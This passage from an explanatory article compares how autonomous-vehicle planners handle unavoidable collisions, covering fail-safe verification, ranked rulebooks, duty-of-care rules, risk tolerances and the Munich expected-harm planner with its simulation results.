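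1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory, based on what other road users will probably do.
2. The safety software computes the occupancy sets and finds the last moment on that trajectory at which the car could still escape a collision.
3. From that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all the occupancy sets. The car brakes if braking is enough, and otherwise swerves into an adjacent lane. The trajectory must end in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
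4. If the software finds such a trajectory, the car may start on the proposed plan. If not, the car continues with the last plan that passed the check, including its emergency ending.

The safety argument again proceeds step by step. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and from then on always has a verified plan, either a new one or the previous one. The system is a hybrid in which the planner optimises for comfort and the check excludes trajectories that could cause an accident. The software never calculates how severe an injury would be.

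Pek and colleagues tested the method by simulating critical city situations from data they had collected on drives in Munich. The simulated vehicle carried out only safe trajectories, even when its ordinary planner ignored other road users.

Pek and Althoff also carried out 127 tests with a real BMW, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one test they placed a foam car in the lane and used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s before the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped it just short of the foam car. In another test a simulated pedestrian stepped out too late for the car to brake in time, and the car swerved into the empty lane beside it. The tests show that a real car can compute and follow these trajectories in time, but they do not give a crash rate for ordinary traffic, because the researchers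 staged the dangers with foam dummies and simulated road users.

A safety check that constantly interrupts the drive is of little use, so Pek and Althoff also measured how often theirs would intervene. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and a nearby town, and the software later checked the recorded driving. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and could not verify the driver's actions in 101 of them. The researchers examined each case and found that about 47 were unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 or so were false alarms. Many occurred because the software did not yet include right-of-way rules, and so allowed for oncoming cars turning across its path. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The software never controlled the car on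 these drives, so the results do not show how the drivers behind would have coped with the unexpected braking.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee similarly assumes that other people obey traffic law. The main difference is that the Munich software computes what each road user could do in the current situation, while RSS relies on fixed distance formulas.

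### Collisions that someone else causes

A rule against causing crashes seems to permit a vehicle to let avoidable ones happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian waiting on the pavement at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out when it is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Pek and Althoff likewise say that if their vehicle is in a collision, they can prove that someone else broke the traffic rules, which may settle who is to blame but does not protect the pedestrian.

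The objection is stronger for a moving car than for the one waiting at the red light. By staying where it is, the waiting car fails to prevent a collision that the van will cause, whereas a moving car that fails to brake for a careless pedestrian causes the injury itself, even if the pedestrian was at fault.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer this with their rule about avoidable accidents. If another road user does not respond properly and a collision is coming, the vehicle must avoid it if it can do so without causing another accident. To find such a manoeuvre, the software assumes the other road user will carry on, and looks for a path that avoids the collision and ends at a safe distance. The manoeuvre must also respect the vehicle's proper response to everyone else. A car with a green light must therefore brake for another car stuck in the junction. Dagan adds that a car may cross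 a solid line to avoid an oncoming vehicle that has strayed into its lane.

This reply meets the objection where a safe escape exists, but it leaves two gaps. The first is that the duty applies only to manoeuvres that prevent the collision altogether. In the street with the vans, braking cannot do that and swerving would endanger the cyclist, so the rule requires only the proper response, which is to brake at b_min or harder. With the values from the earlier example, braking at 4 m/s² would satisfy the rule, although the car would hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h instead of 20 km/h with full braking. (Both figures leave out the response time.) D'Amato and colleagues close this gap by requiring the vehicle to use all its available braking and steering to make the collision less severe, as long as it keeps its duty to everyone else. An expected-harm term in the cost function would also favour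 full braking.

The other gap is that the rule treats small risks to third parties in the same way as large ones. A swerve that might save the pedestrian's life but would bring the car slightly closer to the cyclist than the safe distance allows is treated like a swerve straight at the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the RSS following distance is considerably larger than the law requires, and that if a vehicle treats too large a distance as its duty to everyone, it may rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have prevented a collision.

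### Standards and recent research

Regulators have adopted a similar combination of duties in general terms. UN Regulation 157 (2020), on automated lane keeping, forbids the system to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and requires it to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, sets out which assumptions about other road users developers must consider in a safety model, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so developers and regulators still have to settle the question Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised about b_max.

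Researchers increasingly use these methods to check decisions made by other software. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a system in which several components each propose a manoeuvre and must supply a fail-safe trajectory with it. A separate program checks that this trajectory avoids everywhere other road users could be in the worst case. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to driving decisions by a large language model. It removes states that break the safe-distance rule and computes fail-safe trajectories in parallel, so the car has a safe alternative if the model's decision is unsafe.

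The checking software also has to cope with failures in the rest of the car. According to a summary in Semiconductor Engineering, *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, another paper from Munich, points out that online verification can detect a bad plan but cannot actively keep the car operating safely if the main planner fails. As a first step, the researchers ran a small backup planner on the kind of embedded computer that carmakers use.

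## Ranking the rules so that a conflict has an answer

When a car has to break one of two rules, its designers can decide which by weighting the rules or ranking them, and the two methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose rule A has a weight of 1,000 and rule B a weight of 100. One trajectory breaks only A, by 0.1, for a penalty of 100. Another breaks only B, by 1.5, for a penalty of 150. A planner that minimises the total penalty chooses the first trajectory, even though A is the more important rule. A planner that ranks A strictly above B chooses the second, because it compares trajectories on B only when they tie on A.

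A weight above 1,500 for A would fix this example. But if the first trajectory broke A by only 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 15,000, and no fixed weight is large enough for every possible breach. Weights are safer when a rule can only be kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives each objective a weight of 2 to the power of the number of objectives ranked below it. Three rules in a strict order get weights of 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking both of the others. If the software also measures how badly the car breaks each rule, it can still put a lower rule ahead of a higher one, since a breach of 0.1 on the top rule adds a penalty of 0.4 and a full breach of the lowest adds 1.

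### Solving one rule at a time

Engineers call a strict priority order lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Lexicographic model predictive control builds the order into the planner's calculations:

1. The solver finds the smallest possible breach of the top rule, taking account of the physical limits of the car but of no other rule.
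2. It freezes that value as a hard constraint. Among the trajectories that remain, it finds the smallest possible breach of the second rule.
3. It works down the list in the same way, and at the end it minimises ordinary costs such as discomfort.

For example, suppose a car is about to pass a pedestrian at the kerb. The top rule requires the car to move at least one metre sideways, and the second forbids it to cross the lane line, which is 0.6 metres away. The solver first keeps every move of a metre or more, since these all satisfy the top rule. From these it selects a move of exactly one metre, which crosses the line by the least, 0.4 metres. Comfort has no influence, because only one position is left. If the two rules were reversed, the car would move 0.6 metres and pass the pedestrian 0.4 metres too close. The planner finds an answer in either order, because the car only has to satisfy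 each rule as far as it can.

With this method, designers don't have to search for weights. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) points out that choosing penalty weights for slack variables becomes impractical as their number grows, and that engineers usually find the weights by trial and error. But the method takes more computing time, because the solver must solve a separate problem for every rule each time the car plans. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) considers this impractical and instead approximates the ranking with a single adjustable objective function, which a standard gradient method can minimise. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) returns to slack variables but arranges them in tiers by priority.

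Wang and colleagues used lexicographic control for what they called an ethical decision-making platform, described in *IEEE Transactions on Vehicular Technology* in 2020. Rasekhipour's University of Waterloo thesis, *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the method to crashes that the car cannot avoid. The planner first separates obstacles that a car may drive over from those it must not hit. It then ranks the second group by the injury or damage that a crash with each would cause, and gives the highest priority to the constraints for the most harmful crashes. The planner uses estimated harm to order the rules and never adds it up across obstacles. As a result, avoiding the most harmful crash takes priority over avoiding any number of less harmful ones, even if several of those would do more damage in total.

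Rasekhipour tested the planner in a detailed computer simulation and then on an autonomous test vehicle, which showed that it was fast enough for real driving. To compute quickly enough, the planner approximates the car's motion and the free space around obstacles with linear equations. This approximation misses some trajectories that the car could follow, so Rasekhipour added a repeated search to recover some of them. If the search misses the only trajectory that keeps the top rule, the planner will break that rule unnecessarily.

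### Rulebooks

A real vehicle has many more than two rules, and people may not have decided how to rank some of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for this situation, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a possible outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance.

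Censi and colleagues write the formulas so that they still guide a car that has to break a rule. If a speed rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that has to speed gets the same score however long or fast it does so, and the rule does not push it to slow down again. They suggest scoring the time the car spends above the limit, perhaps multiplied by how far above it the car goes. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that the impact transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still tries to slow down. No situation is infeasible under a rulebook, so if every outcome is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

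One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
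| c: cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross the line and pass more widely | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest, and the preference for short paths ranks lowest. The rules about the lane and the distance are between them, and neither ranks above the other. Trajectory a is the worst because it breaks the top rule. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Trajectory b does better than c on the lane rule but worse on the distance rule, and no higher rule separates them. Censi and colleagues call b and c incomparable, and the rulebook permits either. They see this as an advantage because a regulator can specify the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

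A manufacturer can then complete the rulebook by ranking two rules that had no ranking between them, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses an existing preference between outcomes. A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add its own details. In the example, ranking the lane rule above the distance rule makes b the best trajectory, and the opposite ranking makes c the best. In tests of nuTonomy's planner with a parked vehicle, the car stayed in its lane when the lane rule ranked higher and crossed the line when the distance rule did.

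Merging two rules of equal rank usually means adding their scores with a weight on each, which reintroduces weights. Another nuTonomy test merged a rule against changing lanes near a junction with one against sharp turns, and the planned path changed with the weight.

In one experiment, the car could not avoid a collision. The researchers gave the planner false input showing two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop. With a single rule that scored every collision by its speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two, giving priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those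 that someone else caused. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

Under the second rulebook, the vehicle accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault. This is defensible if fault reflects a duty not to involve an otherwise uninvolved driver in the crash, but harder to defend if it only protects the manufacturer from claims. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the designers need to justify it separately. Censi and colleagues think engineers should not choose the priorities concerning safety and liability, which belong in national or global regulations after public debate. They regard the order of all the groups of rules as open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

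The company's production software used about 15 rules within a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Several of the researchers have continued the work, and Space War reports that *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* published another paper on rulebooks in February 2026. Halder, Christ and Althoff say the method is attractive because it ranks principles over outcomes. In their example, a car crosses a red light to avoid blocking an emergency vehicle. Its designers don't need to foresee that exact situation if they have already decided which of the two rules ranks higher.

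### The duty of care and the traffic code

Rulebooks provide a way to write down a ranking, but the ranking itself has to come from somewhere. D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford and Stanford, take theirs from American law. They put three rules in order:

1. Keep the duty of care to every road user.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

The first rule also forbids the vehicle from breaching its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. D'Amato and colleagues regard driving as a social contract in which everyone accepts some risk in return for reasonable care from everyone else. They argue that neither the traffic code nor appeal court decisions require a driver to work out which crash would be best for society. They use "harm" in the second rule to mean a collision of any severity, so the vehicle does not have to compare injuries.

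The second rule ranks above the third because of the legal defence of necessity. A driver who uses this defence admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In Florida, the driver must reasonably have believed that there was an emergency, and must not have caused it intentionally. The emergency must have threatened real, imminent and significant harm to the driver or someone else. The driver must have broken the law to avoid that harm, and had no other reasonable way to avoid it. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused. A judge or jury decides whether the driver met these conditions.

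The conditions cover a car that crosses an empty lane to avoid a cyclist, but they discourage swerving into a lane the car cannot see properly, because a court could regard that as negligent. D'Amato and colleagues depart from the defence in one case, where the car itself created the emergency. Such a car might lose the defence in court, but they think it should still put avoiding an injury ahead of obeying the code.

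Some apparent conflicts with the code disappear once courts have interpreted it. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical", and in *Leming v. Texas* the state's highest criminal court explained that a driver may prudently leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. But such decisions apply only in one state, and few traffic cases reach an appeal court.

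This wider view of the law helps to explain why Gerdes stopped treating traffic law as a cost. His earlier work with Thornton started from how people drive, including their habit of bending the rules. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says that the later project began by asking whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving. The researchers found that the law already allowed the exceptions that seemed ethically reasonable, so they no longer needed a cost term to permit them. D'Amato and colleagues add a political argument. If vehicles reliably obey the code, legislators can change how the vehicles drive by changing the code, which keeps them under human control. D'Amato and colleagues also admit that strict obedience may reduce mobility, so the earlier worry about holding up traffic remains.

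### The pedestrian who steps out

To put the rules into a planner, D'Amato and colleagues surround the vehicle with three zones. The outermost is a comfort zone, which other road users can enter only at the cost of a less smooth ride. Inside it is the duty-of-care zone, the smallest distance that counts as reasonable care in the circumstances. The innermost is the collision zone, which is the vehicle itself plus a margin for sensor error. A person who is about to enter one of the two inner zones, or has already done so, is the "imminent hazard". When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a trajectory in the following order:

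1. Avoid the collision, keep the duty-of-care distance to everyone, and obey the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, give up the distance to the imminent hazard, but still avoid the collision and obey the code.
3. If that is also impossible, break the code to avoid the collision, keep the distance to everyone else, and be back within the code or in a safe state by the end of the trajectory.
4. If the collision is unavoidable, brake and steer as hard as necessary to lessen it, still keeping the distance to everyone else.

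D'Amato and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian who suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the automated car crosses the line to avoid a collision that braking in its lane would not prevent, then returns. If another car is coming the other way, swerving would breach the duty owed to that car's occupants, so the automated car must stay in its lane, brake fully and steer as far as the lane allows, even though it will hit the pedestrian. In the street with the vans, the cyclist takes the place of the oncoming car, so the vehicle brakes, regardless of the expected harm of each option.

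*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a Tesla in Romania that collided with an oncoming car after moving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. The principles would have ruled out that manoeuvre if the planner had detected the other car. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that it is hard to justify harming someone who is not part of the dilemma, particularly since nobody can reliably predict the effects of each impact.

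Although the duty of care officially ranks first among the three rules, the car gives up its duty-of-care distance to the pedestrian in the second of the four steps, before it gives up the traffic code in the third. If the car can narrowly miss the pedestrian by staying in its lane, it must do so, even if crossing an empty lane would leave a much wider gap. The duty is strict only toward people outside the conflict. If two pedestrians step out on different sides, both are imminent hazards, and the principles do not rank one above the other. The last step only requires the car to make the collision less severe.

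### Small gains and tolerances

The main objection to any strict order is that the smallest gain under a higher rule outweighs the largest loss under a lower one. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the energy that an impact transfers to human bodies, and a lower rule is to minimise damage to property. A car about to bump a pedestrian at walking pace would have to wreck a row of empty parked cars if that reduced the energy by 1%. A duty of care ranked above harm minimisation has a similar effect between people, since it forbids the life-saving swerve that passes slightly too close to the cyclist.

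In ordinary driving, the objection is weaker than it seems, because a car that obeys a rule scores exactly zero on it. Most trajectories therefore tie on the top rules, and the choice depends on the lower ones. The problem arises when no trajectory scores zero, as in an unavoidable collision, or when the rule concerns the probability of a collision, which is hardly ever zero.

Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, handles uncertain outcomes by giving every rule a risk measure and a limit. The measure might be the average breach, the worst possible breach, or the average over the worst few per cent of cases. A trajectory's risk counts as zero within the limit, and above it only the excess counts. This keeps the planner from pursuing tiny improvements on the top rule and gives the lower rules some influence.

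In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The probabilities are invented for illustration. There is a 0.001 probability that someone will step into the road whatever the car does. Slowing gently raises this to 0.01, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, and braking hard raises it to 0.02. The car has four options:

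- **Keep its speed and position.** It will hit anyone who steps out at 15 m/s.
- **Slow gently.** It will hit anyone who steps out at about 13 m/s.
- **Brake to a stop.** It will not hit anyone, but it will hold up traffic and jolt the passengers.
- **Keep its speed but move one metre out of its lane.** It will not hit anyone, but it will break the lane rule.

The rule against hitting pedestrians comes first and the lane rule second. If the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.001, the car keeps its speed and position, because that satisfies the top rule and breaks no other. With a stricter limit, only braking to a stop and moving over satisfy the top rule. The car then brakes to a stop if the lane rule allows less than one metre, and otherwise moves over. Slowing gently can also be best if the planner considers only the worst outcome and its limit lies between the two impact speeds.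 Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best for every choice of measure and limit.

The example also shows how a tolerance reintroduces the trade-offs that the ranking was supposed to exclude. With the limit at 0.001, the car accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian at 54 km/h to obey the lower-ranked rule about staying in the centre of its lane, although moving over by one metre would remove the danger. The designers have in effect given risk to pedestrians no weight up to the limit and unlimited weight above it. A weighted sum would at least count every increase in risk. The advantage of the limit is that it is a single figure that a regulator can read and dispute, whereas the effect of a weight depends on all the other weights.

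Tolerances can also make preferences inconsistent. Suppose a designer ignores differences of less than 0.1 on the top rule. Trajectory X scores 0 on the top rule and 3 on the next, Y scores 0.08 and 2, and Z scores 0.16 and 1. Y beats X, because they count as equal on the top rule and Y does better on the next. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, since 0.16 is too large a difference to ignore, so the preferences form a cycle. The paper proves that Wongpiromsarn's fixed limits never produce such a cycle. Any tolerance that depends on the difference between two trajectories lacks this guarantee.

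A vehicle may end up with a tolerance that nobody chose, because its computer has to stop calculating in time to act. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that works through the rules from the highest-ranked down. If some way of driving keeps the risk of violating a rule within its limit, the algorithm keeps every option that might do so and moves to the next rule. Otherwise it searches for the lowest risk. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best possible one on each rule. Until that gap closes, a lower rule can influence the choice among options that are not exactly equal on a higher one. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm in a simulation of merging onto a motorway, with rules on collisions, hard braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

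## Estimating expected harm and dividing it among road users

Wongpiromsarn's limits work only if the software can estimate how likely a collision is. A planner that minimises expected harm must also estimate how severe each person's injuries would be, and it often has to choose whose danger to reduce. Suppose a car is driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right makes it more likely to hit the cyclist, while moving left puts its own passengers in more danger because the lorry is much heavier. Any position in the lane therefore divides the danger between the cyclist and the passengers, even on a journey where nothing goes wrong.

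A fall in the total number of crashes can hide an unfair division of danger among road users. Hölzer warns that, as crashes fall, danger might shift from people inside vehicles to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who lack a vehicle's protection.

*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) presents a planner meant to divide expected harm fairly in all kinds of traffic, not only in dilemmas. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich, had described it in a 2022 preprint of the same title. They designed it to follow recommendations by a European Commission expert group and published the code.

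### From trajectories to expected harm

The planner starts with a line along the centre of the lanes that lead to the destination. It generates candidate trajectories that end at different distances to the left or right of this line and at different speeds. Each candidate covers the next two seconds. The car follows the best one for a tenth of a second, and then the planner starts again. This method can miss a good trajectory that lies between two candidates, but it lets the designers use any cost function. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a dissertation on the same planner, reports that looking more than two seconds ahead took more computing time without a significant improvement.

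A neural network predicts the position of every other road user at each tenth of a second. It uses up to two seconds of that person's past movement, the movement of others nearby, and a map. It places a bell-shaped probability distribution around each predicted position, which is wider when the prediction is less certain. The collision probability is roughly the share of this distribution that overlaps the space the car will occupy at that moment. If 3% of a cyclist's distribution lies there, the collision probability is 0.03.

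This figure covers only the uncertainty about where people will go, not the possibility that the sensors have missed the cyclist or put them in the wrong place. Geisslinger also points out that the bell shape assigns some probability to places where a road user could not be, such as beyond the edge of the road. This leaves less probability for the road itself, so the software underestimates the chance of a collision there.

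The planner next estimates how much harm the collision would cause. It first calculates how abruptly the impact would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties, v_A and v_B are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the two parties' relative speed, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s.

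A second formula converts the change in speed into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area to crash records from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the United States road safety agency. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle the impact strikes. With the invented values c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.4 and c_area = 0, a speed change of 9.5 m/s gives a harm of about 0.23, and a change of 13 m/s more than doubles it to about 0.55. People inside vehicles have a different curve from pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm from the same change in speed.

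H is the probability that the collision causes at least a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. This differs from the scale in the example of the street with the vans, where 1 meant death. A badly broken leg and a fatal head injury both count as serious, so two collisions can have the same H even if one is much more likely to kill. Geisslinger and colleagues chose a coarse measure partly because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

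In the crash records, a side impact appears more harmful on the driver's side than on the passenger's side, but only because the passenger seat is often empty. A planner that copied this pattern would treat the passenger side as the better place to hit a car, so the researchers corrected the data to make the two sides equal.

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, which describes the steering system that looks for the lowest cost to society, judges a pedestrian's injuries by the speed of the impact and the occupants' injuries by how far the front of the car would crumple. In its simulations of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, it treats crumpling of more than 0.59 metres as high risk. The designers then have to decide how many centimetres of crumpling are as bad as a given impact speed. The Munich model avoids this choice by estimating the probability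 of a serious injury for everyone.

A person's expected harm at one moment is the collision probability multiplied by H. For the whole trajectory, the planner takes the highest value over the two seconds. It does not add the values, because if the car passed close to a cyclist for half a second, the sum would include nearly the same possible collision five times.

### The risk limit and the cost function

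The planner then sorts the candidates into four validity levels. From best to worst, they are:

1. The trajectory is valid.
2. Its expected harm is above a risk limit, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the maximum acceptable risk.
3. It leads to a collision.
4. It is physically impossible for the car.

The planner considers only the best level that contains any trajectories. Among valid trajectories, it minimises the sum of a harm cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost for how quickly the car reaches its destination. If no trajectory is valid, it minimises only the harm cost.

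The risk limit is a constraint, so the car may not exceed it to save time if it has a valid alternative. Below the limit, the design uses a weighted sum, so a faster journey can compensate for a little more expected harm to a cyclist. Geisslinger simulates a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the danger. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, although it has no rule about overtaking or following distances. Geisslinger leaves open what limit would be morally acceptable.

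Unlike the rules of D'Amato and colleagues, this constraint concerns only the amount of expected harm, so it does not forbid steering at someone who was in no danger. It also stops applying when no option meets it. In the street with the vans, every option would exceed any plausible limit, so the choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist depends only on the harm cost.

### Four terms for dividing harm

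The harm cost combines four terms:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set the importance of the terms, and n is the number of road users.

- **Total harm (J_B)** is the average expected harm of everyone involved. It is the harm-minimising part of the design, and the researchers call it the Bayes principle.
- **Equality (J_E)** is the average difference in expected harm between each pair of road users.
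- **Worst-off (J_M)** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It comes from the maximin principle in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. The software raises this harm to a power of 1 or more, because it would otherwise be far larger than the other terms, which include the usually low collision probabilities.
- **Responsibility (J_R)** adds up the expected harm of the people who are responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a share r between 0 and 1. The planner subtracts this term, so their harm counts for less.

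Geisslinger uses three imaginary choices to show why none of the first three terms is enough by itself:

| Option A | Option B | Prefers A | Prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% probability of harm 1.0, and the other is safe | Both have a 50% probability of harm 0.6 | Total harm | Equality, worst-off |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% probability of harm 0.1, and the other is safe | Equality | Total harm, worst-off |
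| Both are certain to suffer harm, one of 0.6 and the other of 0.5 | Both have a 50% probability of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total harm, equality |

In the first row, minimising total harm puts the whole burden on one person, because 0.5 is less than 0.3 plus 0.3. In the second, considering only equality gives both people the worst possible harm to avoid a tiny difference between them. The third row is less clear, since some people would accept certain but moderate injuries to avoid an even chance of the worst. The problem is clearer in a more extreme case, where the worst-off term would lead the vehicle to choose a certain harm of 0.9 over a one-in-a-million chance of harm 1.0.

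Subtracting too much for responsibility would create a different problem, because the car could then lower its cost by putting a responsible person in greater danger, which would amount to punishment. The preprint's formulas do not rule this out. Its formula for the harm cost prints J_B twice, though the text makes clear that the last term should be J_R. Even with that corrected, the formula subtracts the full responsibility term from an average. Suppose there are five road users and one of them, a pedestrian, has a responsibility share of 0.5. The pedestrian's expected harm adds a fifth of its value to J_B, but J_R subtracts half of its value, so the combined cost falls as the pedestrian's expected harm rises. Geisslinger divides J_R by the number of road users, as in the formula above, so the planner subtracts only a tenth and the combined cost still rises with the pedestrian's expected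 harm.

The planner uses the reachable sets described earlier to compute the area that each road user could lawfully reach, and holds that person responsible for a possible collision outside it. It also assigns every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility depending on its mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic, and it holds a driver responsible for running into the car ahead. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that assigning responsibility will discourage pedestrians from relying on automated cars to stop when they step in front of them. They do not say how large a share each kind of rule-breaking deserves, and they acknowledge that carelessness is different from running into the road to escape an attacker. A car's sensors may not reveal this difference, or the reason for another driver's behaviour, such as a third vehicle that the driver had to avoid.

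In the street with the vans, these shares could determine who gets hit. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the car's passengers are left out. Braking gives the pedestrian an expected harm of 0.40 and the cyclist none, while swerving gives the cyclist 0.30 and the pedestrian none. The average harm is 0.20 for braking and 0.15 for swerving. The difference between the two people is 0.40 for braking and 0.30 for swerving. The greatest possible harm is 0.5 either way, so the worst-off term does not affect the choice. Without the responsibility term, the total for swerving is 0.15 lower than for braking, so the car swerves toward the cyclist.

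If the pedestrian has a responsibility share of r, the expected harm counted against braking falls by 0.20r, so the car brakes only if r is more than 0.75. If the pedestrian were half to blame, the car would still hit the cyclist. A rule against steering at people who are in no danger would protect the cyclist regardless of how much the pedestrian was at fault.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The "ethical" planner used the total-harm, equality and worst-off terms with equal weights. A "selfish" planner minimised only the danger to its own vehicle, and a standard planner ignored expected harm. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were dangerous situations written by hand. The other road users followed fixed paths, so only the car could prevent a collision.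 The simulation therefore could not properly test the responsibility term, and the researchers left it out.

The comparison used the 100 highest values of expected harm for each group of road users, because most values were close to zero. The standard planner exposed every group to the most expected harm. The ethical planner exposed vulnerable road users to much less expected harm than the selfish planner did, while exposing its own vehicle to only slightly more. Vulnerable road users still faced more expected harm than the vehicle did, because a collision hurts them more.

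In the dissertation, Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with weights from an online survey (0.53 for total harm, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off) and also tested each term by itself. The table shows the summed harm from all the simulated crashes, where 1.0 is equivalent to one certain serious injury. The figures for other road users include vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own vehicle | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
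|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total harm only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50, and increased harm to its own vehicle by 0.51. Minimising total harm alone achieved almost the same result, so most of the benefit came from counting other people's injuries at all. Minimising total harm caused slightly less harm overall than the ethical planner, but 0.08 more to vulnerable road users. That difference is less than a tenth of one serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, which is too small to show that the ethical planner's extra terms helped.

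Used alone, the equality term reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.69 compared with minimising total harm, but increased harm to the vehicle by 5.42. The worst-off term performed badly even for vulnerable road users, whom it might seem designed to protect. These figures probably overstate the danger to the vehicle, because it could hit walls and road edges, while the other road users followed fixed paths and could not. The scenarios were also much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition that used scenarios from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the other.

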